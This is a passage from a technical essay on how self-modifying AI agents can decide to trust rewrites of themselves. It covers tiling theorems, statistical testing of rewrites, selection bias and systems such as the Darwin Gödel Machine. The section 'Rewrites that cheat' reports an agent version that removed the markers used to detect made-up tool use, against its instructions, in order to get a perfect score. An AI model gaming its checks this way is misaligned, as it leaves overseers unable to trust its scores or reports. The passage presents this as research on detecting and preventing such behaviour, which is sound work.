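Between these lines, the proof also replaces "what b does" with b's actual actions, which the agent can do because b is quick to compute. So two turns under b are no better than one, which is no better than none. By the same argument, three turns are no better than two, and so on up to c.

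The value of c can't grow with time. The assumption stands for 2^c approximate equalities, one for each run of recent actions. If c is 10, there are 1,024 equalities, and after some turn all of them are nearly exact. If the agent needs more equalities as time goes on, it may never have enough accurate ones. Suppose that the nth equality takes 2ⁿ turns to become accurate and that the agent needs one more every turn. By turn 1,024, only the first ten are accurate, and by turn one million, about nineteen are.

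Appel compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who keeps swimming will arrive, but still stay on the beach because they don't quite trust themselves to keep going at every stroke.

### What stands in the way of a stronger theorem

A rewrite is normally permanent, but the theorem only covers handing over control for c turns. The rival must also be simple enough for the agent to work out all its actions beforehand. The rival can't react to the environment or look at the agent's prices, since the agent doesn't know in advance what those will be. This excludes nearly every successor an agent would want, because a successor that is better at choosing would be hard to simulate. The proof even treats the agent's own later decisions as specific actions, though an agent should be able to trust itself without treating them that way.

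The utility function also makes the problem easier because it is an explicit function of the actions. The agent can calculate afterward what any other sequence of actions would have earned, and so learns to take the $10 bill instead of the $5 and to cross the troll's bridge. But this kind of utility function can't represent a predictor properly, because the agent imagines changing its action while every prediction of what it will do stays the same. So it would refuse to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi.

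Without such a function, the agent must use estimates conditional on what it does. If it takes each unusual action with probability 0.01, the chance that it takes five particular ones in a row is one in ten billion. The conditional estimate divides by that chance, so an error of the same size in the numerator would change the estimate completely. More data doesn't help much, because the agent gets no feedback about actions it doesn't take. This matters most for rewrites. An agent that wrongly puts q at 0.4 for its successor will commit to plan A every time and never see the successor choose. If the rewrite is irreversible, making it removes the program that would have learned from the result.

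Forgetting also limits how far trust extends. Suppose the agent keeps a record of its last 20 actions and considers following b for 30 actions. By the end, it will have lost the record of the first ten and will assume that it acted as usual during those. Its estimate then will be about a situation it isn't in, so the agent can't use that estimate now. Appel finds that trust extends only about as far back as the record does, however large c is.

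In some environments, the agent has good reason not to trust itself. For example, an environment might simulate the agent and give a reward of 0 for whichever action the simulation takes and 1 for the other. A logical inductor ends up unable to predict its own action, so it expects 0.5 from action 0 and 0.5 from action 1, but it expects 0 from "whatever I do". The theorem's assumption fails here, as it should. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent can do better by becoming a different program.

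A follow-up, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, avoids some of these problems by looking only one step ahead. Each program in it outputs an action and the program to run next. The post argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will go on choosing to be one, under four conditions:

- The agent's estimate for "I act" equals its estimate for the action it takes.
- The environment is fair, so learning that this particular agent takes an action is no worse news than learning that another program takes it.
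- Before choosing, the agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and it has the same next programs available.
- If the agent supposes that some fact is true, its estimate now equals what it expects to estimate next turn on the same supposition.

The third condition matters even in a fair environment. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for performing a certain dance, but is only 60 per cent sure of the next step. Another program performs the dance correctly. Any movement the agent chooses has an expected reward of at most 0.6, while handing control to the other program has an expected reward of 1. If the agent can compute the program's next movement, it can copy it and keep its own design.

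Estimates conditional on the agent's action also work better in the hostile environment. The agent expects 0 from each action conditional on taking it, which matches the 0 it expects from acting at all. But the proof requires the four conditions to hold exactly, and a logical inductor satisfies conditions like these only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent explores at random, because the agent then sometimes takes an action that isn't the best by its own estimate. Without exploration, though, its estimates for the actions it rejects may be nonsense. A commenter pointed out that the fourth condition fails for statements the agent will never settle. Someone replied by restricting the condition to facts the agent will know by the next turn, but later in the discussion became less confident even of that.

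### Three theorems about updateless agents

Demski and colleagues start from updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates its options using its prior beliefs. In their model, each rewriting action has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. If a robot could change its own circuits with a soldering iron, the double would be to make the same movements without changing anything. A policy's "effective" version replaces every rewriting action with its double and adds the responses that the rewrites would have forced. An agent following this version behaves the same way but never modifies itself. The effective version is well defined only if rewrites are certain to work and can't undo one another in endless loops.

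Their opening theorem needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Without an assumption like this, an environment could punish agents for keeping their design. Any policy that includes a rewrite has an effective version with no rewrites and the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every choice at once isn't trusting a successor.

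UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it has to estimate what its other choices will be. These estimates can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose a game pays $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that it will press red the second time, pressing red now has an expected value of $4 and pressing green has an expected value of $2, so it presses red. A rewrite that makes it press green both times is worth $10, so the agent will accept it.

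The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions must also look at least as good to the agent as the action the agent actually takes. The button game violates this assumption, because always pressing green is the best policy but pressing green looks worse. Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a rewriting action. If the agent rewrites itself after some observation, the effective version of its policy takes a non-rewriting action there instead. The two policies are equally good overall, so by Policy Coordination the non-rewriting action looks at least as good to the agent as the rewrite.

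The proof is valid, but Demski and colleagues object that its assumption already contains the conclusion. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of them, and its way of making decisions plays little part in the result.

### The third theorem, line by line

The third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Let o be the present observation and a_m a rewriting action. Let ō be the later observation that the rewrite is about and ā the response that it would force there. Write â_m for the double of a_m, N for the set of actions that aren't rewrites, and

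$$W(a, a') = \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a \ \wedge\ \pi^*(\bar o)=a'\big)$$

for the expected utility, by the prior p, of responding to o with a and to ō with a′. The proof also needs two descriptions of the response to ō. In quotation marks, because the agent needn't know which action either of them picks out, they are

$$\text{“}j\text{”} = \text{“}\arg\max_{a'} \max_{a\in N} W(a,a')\text{”}, \qquad \text{“}k\text{”} = \text{“}\arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi^*(\bar o)=a')\text{”}.$$

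"j" is the response to ō that belongs to the best pair of actions, and "k" is the response that looks best by itself. There are five assumptions.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A rewrite changes exactly one response. It can't change the response to the observation at which the agent makes it, and the response it forces isn't another rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A rewrite is worth as much as its double together with the forced response, so a_m is worth W(â_m, ā).
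- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** For every pair of different observations, and every set of actions allowed at the first of them, the agent expects at least as much from "j", with the best action to accompany it, as from the best specific pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that "j" and "k" are the same action.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will respond to each observation with whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, which at ō means "k".

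The proof is a chain of comparisons:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a_m) &= W(\hat a_m, \bar a)\\
&\le \max_{a\in N} W(a,\bar a)\\
&\le \max_{a'}\max_{a\in N} W(a,a')\\
&\le \max_{a\in N} W(a,\text{“}j\text{”})\\
&= \max_{a\in N} W(a,\text{“}k\text{”})\\
&= \max_{a\in N} \mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a)
\end{aligned}$$

1. Fine-Grained Fairness replaces the rewrite with its double and the forced response. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced response to keep track of.
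2. The double isn't a rewrite, so the best action in N does at least as well when the later response is ā.
3. Allowing the best later response in place of ā can't lower the value.
4. Faith in Joint Argmax replaces the specific later response with its description. The agent stops thinking about a particular action and thinks about "the response in the best pair".
5. By Action Coordination, "the response in the best pair" is also "the response that looks best by itself".
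6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will respond to ō that way. Supposing it adds nothing, so it can drop out.

The last line is the value of the best action that leaves the program alone, and the rewrite's value is no higher. The agent reasons only that its action at ō will come from a certain procedure, as the Vingean principle requires, and never finds out what that action will be.

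Replacing the planning routine that depends on F would change the agent's plans on an enormous number of inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the one-response limit a good deal but not remove it for agents that learn, because nobody can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. The proof also has expectations inside expectations, so p has to describe itself. Christiano and his co-authors found a way to do this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

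Fine-Grained Fairness may fail when an agent will later play a game against a copy of itself. If the agent freely chooses to cooperate, that is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A rewrite that forces the agent to cooperate may remove that evidence, but the assumption requires free and forced cooperation to be worth the same. A comment on *in defense of open minded udt* argues for a related reason that updateless agents probably don't tile in general. An agent's decision tomorrow may be correlated with facts unconnected to its decision today, so today's agent may not want tomorrow's to act on those correlations.

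### Knowing what a choice is worth before making it

In the example of the two plans, Faith in Joint Argmax is easy to satisfy. The agent values any specific plan at 0.5 and "whatever my successor picks" at 0.25 + 0.5q, so the assumption holds if q is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the agent has already worked out that A is worth 1, but still knows nothing about B. Fixing A is worth 1. If it leaves the choice open, the successor can go wrong only when B is worth 0, so that option is worth

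$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times q = 0.5 + 0.5q.$$

The assumption now requires q to be exactly 1, which means the agent must be sure that its successor will make no mistakes in choosing. If q is 0.9, leaving the choice open is worth 0.95, and the agent strictly prefers the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a player's full analysis of a position would find a move with a 62 per cent chance of winning. Before doing the analysis, the player might expect 55 per cent, because that is how similar positions usually turn out. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the player to expect at least 62 per cent from "the best move I can find" before finding it. An agent with unlimited computing power would have that number, but a bounded agent would have to do most of its successor's work to get it, which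 is close to what the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

An overestimate also satisfies the assumption. Suppose q is really 0.3, but the agent believes it is 1. Knowing neither plan's value, the agent thinks leaving the choice open is worth 0.75, but it is really worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from fixing A. The agent therefore leaves its program alone and does worse than if it had fixed A. So an agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions keeps its design, even if a different one would be better.

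An alternative version in the paper's appendix requires faith in only one choice at a time, but it needs a stronger assumption about coordination, that learning one of its own responses never changes what the agent thinks is best in other situations. The button example violates this assumption too.

### A draft in which the error averages out

An unsigned 2026 draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to do without this exact knowledge. The draft is probably by Eduard Kapelko. It is on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who also lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" there, and Kapelko is the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

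The draft first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by some amount ε. Only the fourth line of the proof above uses that assumption, and no later line magnifies the error, so an agent whose faith falls short by ε can prefer a rewrite by at most ε. In the example where A is known to be worth 1 and q is 0.9, ε is 0.05, which is exactly how much the agent expects to gain from fixing A. The agent may also be unsure whether "j" and "k" coincide, or whether it will follow its own procedure. The draft shows that the errors from these doubts add to ε without multiplying it.

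The main step is to make ε shrink. The draft supposes that the agent faces the same pair of choices in round after round and that each pair of actions has a fixed true value. Let v be the highest of these values and w(c_t) the value of the pair c_t that the agent chooses in round t. If it is a bounded rational inductive agent, one that doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run and that tests advice promising more than it expects, then

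$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v - w(c_t)\big) \to 0.$$

The draft proves this with a hypothesis that always recommends the best pair and promises v − δ, for a small positive δ. An agent could keep expecting less than v − δ only if the hypothesis's total shortfall in tests grew without limit. But the best pair yields v on average, so the hypothesis's record improves by about δ with each test. The agent must therefore expect at least v − δ in all but finitely many rounds. Because it can't overestimate in the long run, it must also receive at least that much on average, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

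The draft's argument for this has a gap, which the definition of the agent fills. The draft relies on "value tracking", the assumption that average rewards from a pair come to match its true value. This assumption doesn't help with a pair that the agent has tried only a few times. The result still holds because a finite record can't fall without limit, so an agent that kept rejecting the hypothesis without testing it would break the conditions for being a bounded rational inductive agent.

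It is less clear that the result is enough for the chain of comparisons. The sum measures how much the agent actually loses by its choices, while Faith in Joint Argmax is about how much it expects from them. Suppose its successor always picks the right plan, but the agent believes that q is 0.9. The actual loss is 0, but the agent still estimates that it would gain 0.05 by fixing A. The proof nearly closes this gap by showing that the agent's estimate of its own reward ends up near or above v. But the chain uses the logical inductor's estimates conditional on particular actions, and the draft treats the two kinds of estimate as one without showing that they agree.

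Rarely tried options cause a more serious problem for a later theorem in the draft. An agent that stops trying a pair may keep a wrong estimate of its value forever. The theorem's conclusion, that the preference for any rewrite averages out to zero, relies on the agent eventually learning the value of every pair through value tracking.

That theorem also needs conditions on how the agent's choices are related. The draft gives an example in which one action is better than another whatever the agent does later:

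| | Later response 1 | Later response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Worse action | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the agent believes that it will follow the better action with response 2 and the worse one with response 1. It expects 0.2 from the better action and 0.8 from the worse one, so it takes the worse one. To rule this out, the draft at first assumes that the agent's current choice gives no evidence about its later choice. A weaker condition also works, under which the agent checks that the action it takes is the best one for every later response. But this may limit the agent to policies that don't include the best one.

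Exploration removes the need for either condition. In the draft's last version, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though in a smaller and smaller share of rounds, and the average reward from each pair has to stay the same over time. This also fixes the problem with untried pairs. The agent doesn't have to make an irreversible rewrite to learn its value. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it can make the same movements with the soldering iron without rewriting itself, later give the response that the rewrite would have forced, and observe the result. But it still has to give that response, so the experiment is disastrous if the response is.

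Even then, the draft's guarantee covers only the average loss per round. An agent that lost one unit in each of rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have lost seven units by round one million, an average of 0.000007 per round. The average would approach zero even though the losses never stopped. If the agent made an irreversible rewrite in one of those rounds, the later rounds needed to bring the average down might not take place. The draft acknowledges that an agent with only one step can't use the exploration method, and says only that other changes to the agent's behaviour, similar to the commitment to explore, are probably possible.

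The proofs also require the agent and its successor to use the same logical inductor. This helps because every quantity in the argument is then one of the agent's own prices, and the agent can decline a rewrite without first forming beliefs about its beliefs. But a rewrite might give the successor its own logical inductor, with different prices. The draft leaves that case open, which includes any rewrite meant to improve how the agent estimates logical facts.

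## Testing a rewrite, and how errors build up

An agent that can neither prove that a new program is good nor predict what it will do can still run it and count how often it succeeds. Take the new planning routine, and let s be the fraction of all inputs on which it returns a good plan. The code determines s, so s is a logical fact, but working it out exactly would mean running the routine on every input. The agent can instead run it on n inputs that it picks at random. The fraction of good plans among those estimates s with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of

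$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

Even if the routine is deterministic, each new input adds evidence, because the randomness comes from the choice of inputs. If s is 50 per cent, 100 tests give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 400 tests reduce it to 2.5.

Often the agent doesn't need great precision. In an earlier example, the rewrite gained 1 unit for each good plan and lost 30 for each bad one, so its break-even failure rate is one plan in 31. A routine with that failure rate would pass n random tests in a row with probability (30/31)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 92 tests. Passing 92 random tests without a failure is therefore fairly good evidence for accepting the rewrite.

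A clean run of random tests is much weaker evidence for F, which covers every input. A routine that fails on one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9 per cent of the time. If that one failure would destroy the agent, passing 1,000 tests gives little assurance that the routine is safe.

### When the tests don't match the future

Sampling also works only if future inputs resemble the tests. Suppose the routine returns a good plan on 99 per cent of city roads and 70 per cent of mountain roads, and 95 per cent of the test roads are in cities. The routine will score about 97.6 per cent, which is above the break-even point, and the agent will expect to gain about 0.24 units per plan. If half of its later journeys are in the mountains, the success rate will be 84.5 per cent and the agent will lose about 3.8 units per plan. More tests with the same mix of roads would make the agent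 more confident in the 97.6 per cent figure without correcting it.

An agent that knows how its future inputs will differ can correct for this by weighting the results for each type of road. But only about 50 of 1,000 tests would be in the mountains, so its estimate for those roads would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The rewrite itself can also change the inputs. A faster planner might accept journeys that the old one would have rejected, and tests built from the old planner's records would include none of them.

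### Why the best score is too high

Agents usually try several rewrites and keep the one that scores best. Suppose an agent tests 20 rewrites on 100 inputs each, and all of them have a true success rate of 50 per cent. Their scores will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to succeed about 59 per cent of the time, though it is no better than the rest. With 1,000 equal rewrites, the winner would score about 66 per cent.

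Calculated estimates have the same problem, because the agent has probably overestimated the option with the highest estimate. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an example from automated research on robot control. A simulated robot learning to pick up nuts had large peaks in its success rate, but these did not last into late training or appear in a test without randomness.

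The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new inputs, where it will score 50 per cent on average. This takes 100 more runs, on top of the 2,000 already made. But the agent can use the new inputs for this only once. If the winner fails and the agent then tries the runner-up and the next rewrite on the same inputs, it is again choosing whichever rewrite happens to suit those inputs.

The agent can also shrink the winning score towards the average. Suppose the true success rates of its rewrites vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the test scores add noise with standard deviation σ. If both have a bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate for a rewrite that scored x is

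$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

With m at 50 and both τ and σ at 5 points, a score of 59 shrinks to 54.5. If the rewrites are all equally good, τ is 0 and the estimate is 50. The agent can estimate τ from the scores, because real differences between the rewrites make the scores vary more than noise alone would. The shrunken estimate needs no further correction for choosing the highest scorer, as long as the agent has the right m and τ. Fresh tests don't depend on m and τ, so they are safer when the agent can run them.

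A third correction is to require a higher score when there are more candidates. If the old program succeeds half the time, a single rewrite that is no better has a 4.4 per cent chance of scoring 59 or more out of 100. Among 20 such rewrites, the chance that at least one does so is about 60 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the agent should require a score of at least 65. However, the higher threshold also rejects more real improvements. A rewrite with a true success rate of 60 per cent has about a 62 per cent chance of scoring at least 59, but only an 18 per cent chance of scoring at least 65.

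### Predicting an upgrade from earlier ones

An agent must be able to run a program before it can test it. An agent considering buying more hardware can't yet run the programs it would use on that hardware. Hibbard points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that the agent lacks the resources to simulate its better-equipped self, and that the environment would keep changing while it tried.

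Hibbard's agent instead learns from its own history what different actions are worth. For each past action a_i, it works out the value that followed:

$$\mathrm{ov}(h_{i-1}a_i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$

Here h_j is the history up to step j, u is utility, γ is the discount factor and t is the present. The denominator scales up the sum to account for future steps the agent hasn't seen. If utility has been 0.6 for three steps and γ is 0.9, the sum is 1.626 and the denominator is 0.271, so the value is 6, the same as the value of getting 0.6 at every step forever. The agent adds these values to its record of observations and looks for a short program that would probably have produced the whole record. It then uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, including actions that change itself.

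The agent could learn a pattern like the one Ferreira found in chess. A chess program's rating is approximately related to how deeply it searches, so a programmer can predict the rating of a deeper-searching version before building it. Benja Fallenstein put the idea more simply in an email. If an agent's average score has risen with every hardware upgrade, even a model far too small to simulate the world can predict that the next upgrade will raise it again. Hibbard (2015) replied that the learned function can also take account of changes in the agent's utility function and its model of the environment.

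The proposal fits the Vingean principle well, since the agent predicts its score without predicting the moves that will produce it. But it works best for changes similar to ones the agent has made before. Ten successful memory upgrades are poor evidence about a new planning algorithm, and even a reliable trend may level off. The formula also gives poor estimates for recent changes. After one step, it projects that step's utility forever, so an upgrade that takes a day to install gets a very low estimate until the agent has used it for a while.

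### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying program that uses scores on programming benchmarks in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs. The benchmarks are SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. The program is a coding agent, meaning that it uses a language model to write and edit code. It can rewrite its own tools and working methods, but the language model stays the same.

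The system keeps an archive of versions. It admits any new version that runs and can still edit code, even if the version scores worse than its parent. It then picks which versions to modify next at random, giving each a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where α is the version's score and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. A version that scores 50 per cent and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. A version that scores 30 per cent and has none gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to get a turn.

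After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, compared with 20 per cent for the original. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents. A variant of the system that always modified the highest scorer reached 39.7 per cent, and one that kept only its latest working version reached 23 per cent. So a rule that rejects every rewrite with a lower score can prevent the system from finding better programs. The system can safely keep bad rewrites because they run in isolation and the old versions remain available, but an agent with only one copy of itself can't do this.

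On Polyglot, the system chose its best version by scores on a small set of tasks, and the researchers then ran that version on the full benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Hyperagents* with an extended system that can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes.

| System | First and best version, 50 selection tasks | First and best version, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
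| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% → 38.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | 14.0% → 34.0% | 8.4% → 26.7% |

In both cases the best version scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the selection tasks. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first version did equally well on both sets, so the selection tasks were probably not easier. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores could explain the drop, since a score of 38 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of almost 7 points. For Hyperagents, the first version also scored 5.6 points lower on the full benchmark, which suggests that most of the best version's drop came from the selection tasks being easier. In both cases, more than two thirds of the measured gain remained on the full benchmark.

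The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over unevenly to other benchmarks and language models. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, though it had not been exposed to those tasks. But when the researchers ran the version that evolved on Polyglot with two other language models, it beat the original by just over one point each time (33.3 against 32.0 per cent, and 36.8 against 35.6). A rewrite that works well with one language model may help little with another.

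Hyperagents also improved at tasks other than programming. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent on new papers (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 75, over five runs). This gain overstates the improvement in prediction, because the first version scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. An existing program that people had designed scored 63 per cent, which is inside the interval.

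### Better searches and changing tests

A program's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore decides which version to modify by pooling the results of each version and all its descendants. Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and A and its descendants together solve 100 of 250. Version B solves 24 of 60, and B and its descendants together solve 140 of 250. The system will usually modify B. Pooling is closer to the expected-utility calculation because a rewrite's value includes the value of the later rewrites it leads to.

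It is hard to say how much these changes to the search have achieved, because the systems being compared used different language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores on 60 SWE-bench tasks of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 per cent for the later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Some gains are too large to be a selection effect. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. Picking the best of 15 equally good versions would raise the apparent score by only about 12 points.

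In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the tests improve along with the programs. One program writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer's verdicts help steer the search. The reviewer stays fixed for a period, after which a new reviewer can replace it only by doing better on a separate set of examples with known answers. If the reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

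The system compares candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate instead of the raw score. It first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates on the results and takes the value that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding. A program that passes 9 tests out of 10 gets about 64 per cent, and one that passes 85 out of 100 gets about 78 per cent. This favours programs with long records over those that passed a few tests by luck, though the highest of many cautious estimates can still be too high.

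The design also uses three separate sets of tasks. The program that proposes changes can see results on the first set, the system chooses between versions on the second, and nobody uses the third until the search is over. The best coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of the DeepSWE benchmark tasks in the third set. The agent from a similar search with fixed tests passed 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8 per cent at the same low effort setting.

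### Rewrites that cheat

A search that rewards high scores will also find ways of raising the score without doing the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the problem of a language model that sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool result instead of running the tool. To detect this, they marked real tool use in the logs and looked for the same marks in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model had made up the tool use. One version got a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the marks, though its instructions told it not to change them. The model could then still make up tool use without the test detecting it. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 and did reduce the problem.

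Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they left the code that calculated the score visible. They had hidden that code here, but the agent could still edit the logs that the code relied on. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify and also searches the test records for signs of cheating. AIDE², another self-modifying system, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

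Fresh inputs and stricter thresholds correct for luck, so they don't help against this kind of error. A rewrite that disables the detector will pass on every new input. The error can also happen without deliberate cheating. In one of Jaiswal's experiments, a simulated robot had to insert a plug, and a change that made it push deeper increased its reward but lowered its success rate.

### Limiting the chance of any bad acceptance

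The systems so far choose by score and put no limit on how often they will accept a change that doesn't help. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, add such a limit. The agent may search for a promising rewrite in any way it likes. It must then freeze the candidate and compare it with the present program on fresh data, using a test that would pass a useless rewrite with probability at most α_k. Here k counts every attempt, including the failures. One suitable choice is

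$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to at most δ however many attempts there are, so the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't improve the program is at most δ. With δ at 5 per cent, the limit is 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, about 0.83 per cent for the second and about 0.045 per cent for the tenth.

Later rewrites therefore need more evidence. If the scores are between 0 and 1 and a rewrite improves the average by μ, the agent will accept it with probability at least 1 − β if it runs more than

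$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2$$

paired comparisons. For an improvement of 10 points and a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, this comes to about 2,400 comparisons on the first attempt, 3,700 on the tenth and 5,000 on the hundredth. An improvement half as large needs four times as many.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a numerical integration program that adjusted its own settings, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight quick comparisons, it made at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the full rule, it made none. The full rule needed about nine times as many comparisons, and raised final performance only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent. A simpler rule, with a fixed 5 per cent limit on each attempt, also led to no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons. Under a stricter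 definition of success, even the quick comparisons led to no bad changes, so these experiments don't show that an agent always needs the full rule.

They also ran it on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, the system trained three new versions and picked the best. In the first round, the winner gained 11.7 points on the selection data and 11.9 on 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the system adopted it. In the second, the winner gained 0.43 points on the selection data but lost 0.016 on the fresh data, so the system kept the version it already had. The second winner's gain on the selection data was probably mostly luck from picking the best of three.

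An agent can't keep accepting changes forever under such a rule unless its tests get more powerful. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good rewrite as for a useless one. The chance of accepting an excellent rewrite on attempt k is then at most 1,000α_k, so with δ at 5 per cent, the agent can expect to accept at most 50 rewrites in its lifetime. The rule also covers only whether the average score improves, so a rewrite that raises the average but occasionally causes a catastrophe counts as an improvement.

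*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) built a similar rule into a larger coding system. Compared with a version whose added parts did nothing, the full system solved four more of 52 tasks with one strong language model and five more with another. This is weak evidence, even if no task got worse. If each changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, all four would be better one time in 16, and all five one time in 32.

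A rewrite that fixes old failures may also break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, deal with this by measuring the two effects separately. Let Z be the present program's failure rate, L the contribution to the average score from tasks it fails, and D the average size of the change on tasks it gets right. Then

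$$\text{improvement} \ge L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

Suppose the program fails 40 per cent of the time, L is 0.08 and D is 0.05. The rewrite then improves the average by at least 0.05. But the agent has only estimates of these three quantities. If each could be off by 0.02, the guaranteed improvement drops to about 0.017. This is still above 0, so the agent accepts the rewrite.

The rule stops working for very good programs. It treats every change on tasks the program gets right as a possible loss, and eventually too few failures remain to outweigh those possible losses. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, an allowance of 0.05 for D and a total measurement error of 0.04, it can't approve anything once the average score reaches 0.915. Cai and colleagues show that the agent can improve beyond this limit by measuring losses directly, though smaller improvements may still take more and more testing to confirm.

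### A long series of rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that 100 rewrites do none is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through all 100 rewrites, the agent would have to reduce the risk to about 0.05 per cent per rewrite. For an endless series of rewrites, any fixed risk is too high. The risks have to shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite, as the sum of the limits α_k does.

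Errors may not be independent. Suppose the agent uses the same test for every rewrite, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that this test is faulty. The chance of avoiding harm is then 99 per cent, whether the agent makes one rewrite or 100, so it should spend its effort on checking the test.

Comparing expected utilities one rewrite at a time doesn't prevent this build-up. Suppose each rewrite multiplies the agent's utility by 1.02 but has a 1 per cent chance of reducing it to 0 for good. Each rewrite then multiplies expected utility by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the agent accepts it. After 100 such rewrites, the agent's expected utility is 2.65 times as high, but there is a 63 per cent chance that its utility is 0. Accepting them all is the right choice if the agent's utility function really values the outcomes this way, so designers who would be horrified by that choice have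 given the agent the wrong function.

Small losses can also add up. An agent might accept a rewrite that saves memory if tests show it is at most one point worse than the present program. Twenty such rewrites could lower the score by 20 points, even though each passed its test. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this "bio-creep". The agent can prevent it by comparing each rewrite with the original program as well as the latest one.

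### Imperfect choice and imperfect knowledge

Tětek and colleagues asked how far an agent can drift if it falls slightly short of the perfect maximiser in Everitt and colleagues' safety proof. They gave the agent one of four flaws:

- An *ε-optimiser* makes choices whose expected utility is up to ε below the best available.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
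- An *ε-ignorant* agent has probabilities for its next observation that are wrong by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

Only the first flaw gets worse through self-modification. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by γ for every step of delay. A loss of d at step t therefore looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1)d from the first step. An ε-optimiser may overlook anything smaller than ε, so it may choose a successor that will lose as much as

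$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

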